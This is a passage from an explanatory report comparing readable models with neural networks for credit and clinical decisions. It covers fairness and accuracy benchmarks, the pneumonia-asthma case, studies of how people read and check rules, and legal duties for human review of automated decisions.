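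The 500 disagreements may also be unevenly distributed across groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that explanation models could be up to 21% less faithful for disadvantaged groups than on average. If 2,000 of the bank's applicants, a fifth of the total, belong to a minority and the rules match the network for only 89% of them, that group accounts for 220 of the 500 disagreements.

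Explanations can also be wrong in the other 9,500 cases, because models that agree may still rely on different features, as Rudin warns in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Suppose the network refuses people for missed payments and the rules refuse people for high debt. An applicant with both problems gets the same answer from each, but the rules give the wrong reason. A bank that runs both models can compare their answers before it sends a letter, which catches every difference in outcome but not a wrong reason for the same outcome.

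*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts some trained networks into rule lists that make the same prediction as the network for every possible input. A bank could replace its network with such a list without changing any decisions. But the list has to reproduce all of the network's behavior, so for a large network it would probably be much too long to read.

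## Tests on credit and clinical data with other readable models

None of the EVOTER and NeuroRule tests used loan records, so evidence about lending must come from other readable models. The most common is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about an applicant by a fixed weight and turns the sum into a probability of default. Banks often present it as a scorecard that assigns points to each fact.

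### One lender's applicants

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared logistic regression with a neural network on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The 12-month default rate was 15.2%. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and the network 0.792.

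Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,520 of them would default, and the lender approves the 7,000 with the lowest risk scores. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between the two models means the lender approves about 635 defaulters with logistic regression and about 510 with the network. At the earlier example's $1,000 profit on a repaid loan and $6,000 loss on a default, replacing 125 defaulters with borrowers who repay raises profit by $875,000.

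The network also put one group at a greater disadvantage than logistic regression did. Alcarva describes this group as marginalised by ethnicity and economic position. The disparate-impact ratio, which is the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's, was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the network. If the lender approves 60% of other applicants, these ratios mean 402 and 348 approvals per 1,000 applicants from the group. The ratio rises towards 1 as a lender approves more people, so the comparison is fair only if both models approved similar shares of applicants.

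Logistic regression had a low ratio even though it excluded sensitive attributes, so an auditor couldn't have found the disparity by reading its list of inputs. But a low ratio doesn't prove discrimination. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, defines fairness as avoiding *unjustified* inequalities and accepts that lenders have to distinguish between people by risk. Alcarva also reports that, among people who would have repaid, logistic regression's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalised group, which is harder to defend.

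Alcarva reduced the disparity by adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities while the first learns to avoid them. This raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, both higher than for the untreated logistic regression. The nonprofit research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers reported similar results in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). Automated searches through many alternative models reduced disparities while losing less accuracy than dropping or adjusting suspicious factors. The best methods didn't depend on explaining the model first. A lender can therefore make its approvals more equal without readable rules, but it needs to measure approvals by group.

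Alcarva's Brier score for logistic regression suggests a problem with the model's predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Giving every applicant the same 15.2% chance of default would score 0.152 × 0.848, or 0.129. Logistic regression scored 0.162, which is worse. Giving defaulters extra weight in training can inflate the predicted probabilities without much effect on how applicants are ranked, so the AUC may still be sound. But a lender couldn't safely compare such probabilities with a profit cut-off of one in seven.

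### Fourteen sets of loans

The gap at a single lender may not be typical. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. The table shows the average AUC for some of these methods.

| Model | Type | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 0.764 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 |
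| T2G-Former | Best network trained on the loans themselves | 0.749 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Ordinary neural network | 0.740 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.715 |

Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They did as well as the best network trained for the task, and their lead over logistic regression has been stable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

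When Baesens and colleagues compared only the best model of each type, one standard test found no significant difference between logistic regression and either CatBoost or T2G-Former. With only 14 datasets, this is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. They also split the loans at random, so the benchmark doesn't show how the models would perform on next year's borrowers.

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A bank gives it past loans and new applications together, and it predicts defaults without further training. These models help most when data are scarce. With 750 loans, one such model, TabPFN-3, scored 0.700 and logistic regression scored 0.673. But TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression's average error was under 0.1 points. Baesens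 and colleagues consider this a minor problem for ranking applicants but a serious one for managing a bank's overall risk.

These models also make refusals harder to explain, because an applicant's score depends on both the network's weights and which past borrowers the bank included in the table. Baesens and colleagues therefore want researchers to check whether explanations stay the same when those borrowers change, and whether the explanations reflect the bank's own customers or patterns from the artificial tables. Otherwise, a bank could send an applicant a reason based more on the artificial tables than on its own lending.

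### Additive models

Logistic regression is among the least flexible readable models, so its deficit overstates the cost of readability. It assumes, for example, that a rise in the debt-to-income ratio from 0.10 to 0.20 matters as much as a rise from 0.40 to 0.50. A generalised additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve, and some versions add terms for pairs of facts:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

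Each *f*ⱼ is a graph that a loan officer can look at, and the score is the sum of the values read off the graphs, so there are no conflicts between rules to settle. Both official American methods for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter depend on each fact having its own points. This is the case without the pair terms, but if the model includes them, the lender has to decide how to divide a pair's points between two facts.

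In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) tested an additive model, a type Baesens and colleagues didn't include. They used loans from the online platform LendingClub, training on loans up to July 2015 and testing on later ones. The additive model scored an AUC of 0.674, boosted trees 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. Ten facts about each borrower were almost as useful as the full set of more than 80. Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune the boosted trees much, so with more tuning they might have scored higher than the additive model.

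They also show that pair terms are easy to misread. One seemed to mean that people with small loans and high incomes default more than people with large loans and low incomes, which they found contrary to financial sense. But a pair term only corrects the sum of the two separate curves. If a small loan contributes −0.4 to the risk score, a high income −0.5 and the combination +0.2, the total is −0.7, so the applicant's predicted risk is still below average. Nine pair terms improved one accuracy measure by at most 0.4%, so a lender could leave them out.

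The largest comparison with networks is a review of published tests, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025). Neither type of model was consistently better across the 143 papers it reviewed, which covered 430 datasets from many fields. Networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, but that advantage shrank over the years.

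An additive model may also hold up better when conditions change. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one that ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a large collection of datasets. They also compared it with boosted trees on data that differed from the training data, and found that the additive structure helped. This resembles NeuroRule's better results on unusual patients, which came from an unrelated group. It matters to lenders because new borrowers in a recession differ from earlier ones.

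Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in popular additive models, although they can be plotted, are so jagged that practitioners can't compare them with what they know. Koike restricts each pair to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with unrestricted pairs, so part of the gain from pairs depends on shapes that are hard to check.

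Scorecards are simpler still, since a person can add up the points by hand. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) used boosting to build them on 12 datasets. For classification tasks, these scorecards had competitive accuracy and needed 60% fewer rules on average than those of AutoScore, an existing tool. *FlagGAM* (2026), which also learns rules for an additive model, warns that the thresholds in such models may reflect bias or quirks of measurement, even when they look like expert knowledge, and should not be treated as causal without checking.

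In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public contest on home-equity loan applications, which drew wide attention to the idea that readable models can compete on credit data. FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and colleagues at Duke University instead submitted a readable additive model, which they found was about as accurate as the best black boxes. A team from IBM won with a short set of IF-THEN rules. The team found those rules by mathematical optimisation, so the contest supports using readable rules but not using evolution to find them.

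### Tools that produce reasons for refusals

A lender that keeps a black-box model needs a tool to find the reasons for each refusal. FinRegLab and its Stanford partners tested tools from seven companies and open-source tools such as SHAP on four credit-card models, which ranged in complexity from a logistic regression with more than 40 inputs to a neural network with several hundred. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a shorter paper from the project, lists the test criteria as fidelity, consistency and usability.

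Some tools reliably identified the inputs that mattered for legal purposes, even in complex models, but no tool was best at every task. FinRegLab concluded that lenders have to match the tool to the model and the task, and use knowledge of the data to interpret its output. This is some evidence that a lender can find the true reasons for a network's refusals, but a lender can't assume that its own tool is reliable. FinRegLab's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's charitable arm, which have an interest in the results.

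### Evolved trading rules

Anyone can repeat tests of evolved trading rules, because past prices are public. In a 1999 paper, Allen and Karjalainen used a genetic algorithm to evolve rules for trading the S&P 500 share index, using daily prices from 1928 to 1995. After trading costs, the rules didn't consistently beat buying and holding the index in periods not used to evolve them. In 1997, Neely, Weller and Dittmar had reported better results with currencies, where their evolved rules made significant profits on six exchange rates between 1981 and 1995.

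Allen and Karjalainen compared their trading rules with holding the index, so their results don't show whether a network would have done better. Readable reasons are also less needed in trading than in lending, where an applicant who is refused a loan can demand an explanation.

### The pneumonia models

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because they had received intensive care, came from a large American project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, in which neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

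A less accurate rule-learning program produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers saw that this was dangerous and that the networks must have learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they couldn't find out which other patterns needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore rejected the networks and used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be fixed by changing one weight.

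Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to some of these records. The data contained 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The researchers also predicted which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days, training on almost 200,000 patients with 3,956 facts about each. The table shows AUC on new patients.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
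|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The study did not train a new neural network. Earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which puts them roughly level with the additive model with pairwise interactions.

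The additive model's graphs again showed the asthma pattern, along with a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got care sooner. A doctor can delete or redraw such a graph. Since each graph averages zero across the patients, deleting one doesn't change the average prediction. The graph for heart rate showed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates had been recorded as zero.

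*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later AAAS account by Caruana, adds that the rule-learning program had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Nobody in the 1990s knew those patterns were in the data, although Caruana believes the network had learned them. The missing rules would have been harmless if the hospital had used the rule set to make decisions, because a pattern absent from the rules couldn't have affected those decisions. But the omission shows that reading a short rule set is a poor way to check a network trained on the same records.

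Repairing a model takes medical judgment, because the records don't show what happens to asthma patients who go home. The repaired model would probably also score slightly worse on the old records, since they contain the pattern the doctor removed. The slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) point out that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under the care patients actually receive. The model needs repair only if somebody will use it to choose treatment.

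The readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to examine, so Caruana and colleagues list the terms that contribute most to an individual patient's score. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of being readmitted, the top two were 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year. This explains the prediction well, but it wouldn't expose every flaw in the model. A pattern like the asthma one could go unnoticed among the thousands of terms until it mattered for a patient's score.

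### Treatment policies for sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and adjust both as the patient's condition changes. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) explains that this sequence of decisions suits reinforcement learning. Most of the policies in this field are neural networks. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) reports a survival rate of 97.81% for one of them. Like the 99% for the diabetes rules, this figure is an estimate from old records. The review also calls for readable policies and for more robust ways to evaluate policies like this one.

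Old records are even less informative when a policy makes repeated decisions. Suppose a policy makes six decisions per patient and agrees with the doctors 80% of the time, independently at each step. Only 26% of patients, or about 3,000 of 11,482, will have received the treatment it recommends at every step. If it agrees half the time, under 2% will have, or about 180 patients.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits decision trees to doctors' treatment choices in records of sepsis patients, then derives candidate policies from the trees. One version uses a separate tree to predict when a doctor will switch treatments. These policies can stay close to existing practice, so more of the patients in the records can be used to evaluate them. However, the method can't find treatments that doctors never use.

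Other researchers call a policy interpretable on weaker grounds. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) sort patients into clusters and use a network with attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to parts of the input. Seeing those weights doesn't let a doctor follow the steps from the patient's facts to the dose. The researchers report high "treatment accuracy" on two databases of intensive-care patients. If that means agreement with the recorded treatments, it shows that the policy imitates doctors well, but not that patients would do better under it.

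### Tables, images and long records

The tests that found small gaps between readable models and networks used tables of meaningful columns, such as income or blood pressure, where Rudin would expect small gaps. On such data, an additive model should come close to the best alternative, so a bank or hospital should test one before accepting the loss in performance seen with logistic regression.

The gap is much larger for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Baesens and colleagues call neural networks the uncontested best method for such data. In credit, they think networks help most with loan documents, connections between borrowers and measurements that change over time. They also cite a model from the online bank Revolut, whose reported gains come from training on customers' transactions and event histories. A scorecard entry such as "two missed payments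 in the past year" reduces that history to one number and discards what happened before and after each missed payment.

However, networks don't always do better on long records. The readmission data included lab results, earlier hospital stays and summaries of doctors' notes, and an additive model matched boosted trees once people had turned these into columns. A hospital that wants readable rules for data that people can't turn into useful columns, such as most scans, would need a hybrid like the one Thoma and colleagues built, in which a network supplies the facts for the rules.

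## Experiments with readers: whether people can understand and check rules

Applicants, doctors and auditors benefit from readable rules only if they read them correctly. The diabetes rules allow a small test of this, because Shahrzad and colleagues printed an evolved rule set alongside a domain expert's plain-English version.

### The expert's version of the diabetes rules

Shahrzad and colleagues write that the features are binary, so each is 1 if true of the patient and 0 if not. Anyone can therefore check the translation by hand. As the first section showed, rule 2, which prescribes glyburide, leaves out only patients aged 10 to 20, while the expert's version leaves out those aged 60 to 70.

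Rule 5 prescribes tolazamide if the input for ages 80 to 90 is at least 2.29 times the input for newborn admissions. For a newborn, the threshold is 2.29 and the age input can't exceed 1, so the condition fails. For everyone else, the threshold is 0 and the condition holds. The expert's version of the rule has the opposite meaning.

| Rule | Drug | Who matches the printed rule | Who matches the expert's version |
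|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Glyburide | Everyone except patients aged 10 to 20 | Everyone except patients aged 60 to 70 |
| 3 | Glipizide with metformin | Everyone except patients whose first diagnosis is digestive and whose second isn't diabetes | Patients with a diabetes diagnosis |
| 4 | Pioglitazone | Everyone except patients whose third diagnosis is circulatory | Patients with a circulatory diagnosis |
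| 5 | Tolazamide | Everyone except newborn admissions | Newborn admissions |

A misprint could explain some of this. Rule 2 requires the input for ages 60 to 70 to be at least 1.2 times the input for ages 10 to 20. If "at least" should have been "at most", the expert's version would be right. But the same change wouldn't make the expert right about rules 4 and 5, because both sides of those rules are 0 for most patients, who would still match.

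Readers can also see from the table, but not from the translation, that nearly every adult patient matches rules 2, 3 and 5, which recommend three different treatments. In this task, the program chooses between matching rules by their coefficients, but the published rules don't include them. Even a reader who does all the arithmetic correctly can't tell which drug most patients would get. The default drug, glipizide, would go only to a patient aged 10 to 20 whom the hospital had admitted as a newborn.

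Rule 6, the insulin rule, is Shahrzad and colleagues' example of how readable rules expose a possible bias. It excludes Asian patients, and they point this out. However, the rule has a second racial condition that they don't mention:

$$0.03 \times \text{Hispanic} \;\le\; 0.76 \times \text{emergency room}$$

A Hispanic patient who didn't come through the emergency room fails this test, because 0.03 is more than 0, so Hispanic patients can match the insulin rule only if they arrived as emergencies. Other patients can match it either way. The expert translated this as "was admitted in emergency", which applies to everyone and doesn't mention race. Another condition in the rule names African American patients but has the same effect for every race, since it only excludes patients sent by a court. An auditor who read only the translation would find one of the three conditions that mention race,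 while an auditor who searched the rules for racial terms would find all three but would need the arithmetic to see which ones matter.

This example involves one rule set and one expert, so it doesn't show how often people misread rules. It does show that a specialist can misread rules that are fully visible, and that the error can go unnoticed in a paper about explainability. The mistakes could still be found with pencil and paper, which wouldn't be possible with a sizable neural network. A program could also prevent most of these mistakes by trying every combination of 0 and 1 and printing which cases match.

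The expert considered the rule set a meaningful treatment policy, and emergency-room physicians also found the evolved blood-pressure rules meaningful. In the published example of those rules, only the first matching rule applies, so three of the 16 rules are never used because an earlier rule covers all their cases. For instance, rule 6 predicts normal pressure whenever the current average is below 97.53, and rule 7 makes the same prediction for only some of those patients.

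*On Cognitive Preferences* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation, and questions the common assumption that simpler rules are always more plausible. Experts who approve a rule set are reporting that they find it plausible, which they can do without understanding it. Preferring one kind of explanation doesn't show understanding either. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants consistently preferred decision trees to probabilities and counterfactuals, but the researchers warn that this doesn't establish whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

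### Working out what a model will do

A better test is to ask people questions that have right answers. Researchers at Stanford tested 47 students on a data-mining course this way, using rules for diagnosing six diseases from patients' records. Some students saw a decision set, in which each rule applies independently, and the others saw a decision list, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

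Each student answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis, that is, whether those facts guaranteed the decision, as a sufficient reason does. The students also used the rules to describe two diseases in their own words.

| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
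| Description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| Description | Average time for correct answers | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

Students who saw the list often forgot that a later rule applies only to patients not covered by any earlier rule. In both groups, some students described just one rule when several led to the same disease. The second mistake matters for policies that add up coefficients, because several rules together produce the decision.

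These results favor rule sets, but they don't carry over easily to evolved ones. The researchers designed their program to avoid overlaps, and on average, any two of its rules both applied to only 9% of patients. In the diabetes set, rules 2 and 5 both apply to almost everyone. The students also knew formal logic. The two groups saw rules from different programs, so the order of the rules may not explain the whole difference.

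Other experiments examined what makes a rule set slow to read. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) sets out to test the number of lines, the repetition of variables and the use of intermediate concepts, such as defining "high risk" once and then using the term in later rules. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and coworkers in which longer explanations, more repetition and more concepts made the 100 participants slower and less satisfied. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) studied layout in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* and found that some design choices greatly affected how fast people processed rules but had little effect on accuracy. A better layout might therefore help a loan officer with a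 queue of applicants work faster, but it probably won't prevent mistakes like the expert's.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules directly with weighted sums. Its 340 participants had to predict the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. One group saw a small decision tree that imitated the network, another saw a list of weights that did the same, and a third saw a mixture of the two. The rules therefore explained a network and were not the policy itself. Each participant made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on the screen and some without it.

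With the tree in view, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. When they had to remember the tree, both figures fell to 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. For people given weights instead of a tree, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. On wines, people who remembered the weights did better than people who remembered the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). On mushrooms, with the explanations in view, people did better with the tree than with the weights (78.7% against 65.6%), perhaps because the mushroom data fit a simple sum less well. Neither format was better overall, and staff who use rules evidently need to keep them in view.

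Even with the tree in view, people made a fair number of mistakes. The tree agreed with the network in 90% of the cases shown. If a participant's answer differs from the tree's in a share *s* of cases, and these differences are unrelated to the tree's own errors, the participant's accuracy is

$$0.9(1-s) + 0.1s$$

An accuracy of 78.7% gives an *s* of about 14%, and 74.8% gives 19%. So people misapplied a tree with only two or three levels in roughly one case in six. They were also the better readers, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, 47% of everyone screened, who failed their "straightforward comprehension screening". A lender can't do the same with applicants who don't understand its letters.

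The participants then tried to change one fact so that the network would give the other answer, which is what a refused applicant needs to do. On wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. People who had seen rules made smaller changes, probably just enough to cross a threshold they remembered. But crossing a threshold in the tree doesn't always change the network's answer, so an applicant could meet every threshold in such an explanation and still be refused. If the rules themselves made the decision, crossing the right threshold would always work, so this part of the experiment understates how useful rules could be as a policy.

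### Noticing that a model is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether people who understand a model catch its mistakes more often. The models were weighted sums, not rules. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could make a difference.

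In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result.

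Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that showing people the model's weights overloaded them with information. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a message pointed out that certain apartments were unusual, and seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage. This suggests that banks and hospitals could flag unusual cases. The evolved lending policy in the earlier example would approve someone with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.90 and no job, and a warning that no past applicant resembled this one might help a loan officer more than the printed rules.

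Clinicians had a similar problem with explanations of a neural network. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that the model had used most.

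Some of the models were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its explanation highlighted body fat, which should have warned a clinician. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with biased predictions, 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI. With explanations, it was still 9.1 points lower, and the researchers concluded that the explanations hadn't reduced the harm. An ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, so clinicians were taking the advice whether it was good or bad.

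A clinician might find that bias easier to reject if it were written as a rule, such as "IF body mass index is above 30, THEN heart failure", than if it were shown as a highlighted patch on an X-ray. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers suggested text might work better than images. But the experiment didn't test rules. Nearly 67% of the participants also didn't know that models could be systematically biased, and people who aren't looking for a bias could overlook it in a rule too.

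The form of the advice may matter more than the explanation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a fact about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. An IF-THEN rule ends with an action, so it normally works as a recommendation. A hospital could show doctors only the conditions a patient meets and let them choose the action, though the experiment didn't test this with rules.

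### Making better lending decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared several kinds of explanation in a lending task. Each of their 288 participants approved or refused eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group had no AI, another saw a model's prediction, and four saw the prediction with an explanation in the form of similar past cases, SHAP values, counterfactuals or a rule produced by Anchors. The rule again explained a model and was not itself a lending policy.

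Cau and Spano found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups at a threshold of 0.01, which they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The results for SHAP values (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) came close to that threshold, but the result for rules was not significant even at the usual 5% level. In the abstract, they still claim that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from any of the explanations.

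The model's stated confidence did change people's decisions. The odds that a participant agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high when its stated confidence was high. Displaying a rule's coefficient beside its recommendation might have the same effect on a lender's staff, even if the coefficient came from a search and carries little information about the chance of repayment.

Explanations can also make people follow a model more without making their decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who read a neutral explanation written by a language model followed the AI's predictions more often than those who saw predictions alone, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The 2025 review found that rule-based and example-based explanations often increased people's reliance on predictions, including wrong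 ones.

Most participants in these experiments were not lenders. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience with loan approval at 1.83 out of 5 on average. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how well 316 people understood explanations in a credit-application task, and only six of them claimed extensive knowledge of such applications. Professionals may behave differently. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made better decisions when encouraged to question AI advice.

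People may also prefer not to know a model's reasons. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, registered a test in which participants help decide how a private American lender allocates real $10,000 loans. Only some participants' pay depended on repayment. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports that when an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were described as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that people were avoiding uncomfortable facts and not just extra reading.

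This weakens the argument that readable rules expose bias. Anyone can notice that the insulin rule excludes Asian patients, but only if they are motivated to check. A bank that pays loan officers based on results probably shouldn't rely on them to inspect its rules for discrimination, and could give that job to staff whose pay doesn't depend on the loans.

### What refused applicants can spot

Loan applicants know their own income and payment history, so they are well placed to notice a wrong input, but unlike loan officers, they have never seen how the lender treats other people. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in Britain, tested whether consumers could detect when an algorithm had used incorrect data or flawed logic to make a credit decision.

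The type of explanation significantly affected whether people caught errors, but the effect depended on the error. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by an Australian finance industry group, reports that simply listing the data the algorithm had used made incorrect inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that consumers welcomed extra information about how the algorithm worked and felt more confident about disagreeing with it. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they could find a wrong input.

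This complicates the formal analysis's claim that readable rules have the advantage of letting applicant E see which facts to check. E might do better with a short notice such as "we recorded two late payments" than with a list of everything the lender considered. A rule set makes such a notice easier to write, because its conditions identify the facts that decided the case. But the lender has to include the recorded values. If an American notice gave only "late payments" as the reason, E wouldn't learn from it that the lender had counted two when there was only one.

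## Human overrides: legal duties, designs and results

An applicant who spots a miscounted late payment still needs someone at the bank with the power to change the decision. Several laws require such a person, and many organisations add one voluntarily, hoping a human reviewer will catch the system's mistakes. In field studies, reviewers sometimes catch them, mainly when they have information the system lacks.

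### When the law requires a person

A person affected by a fully automated decision can generally ask for human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidelines from European data protection authorities in 2018 say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. This review happens after the decision, and only if the applicant asks for it. A bank can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but if a loan officer routinely applies the score and has no real influence on the result, the decision still counts as fully automated.

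Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of relying too much on a machine), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires a bank or hospital that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision. The Act requires that kind of check only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A neural network can meet these requirements, since staff can reverse its output without knowing how it arose.

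American credit law does not give refused applicants a right to human review, although ECOA lets them demand reasons. The OCC's November 2026 framework discusses human review without requiring it. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, and "human-on-the-loop" to mean that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may decide how closely to involve people based on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, the number of cases and whether the action is reversible. The OCC prepared the framework with help from AI and notes that a person "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, which meets the framework's definition of human-in-the-loop.

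The strictest American duties concern health coverage. A Medicare Advantage plan that expects to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary must first have a physician or another professional with relevant expertise review the case. If the patient appeals the refusal, a different physician must decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only licensed clinicians to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. These rules focus on denials, so software can still approve treatment by itself. None of them sets a minimum time for review.

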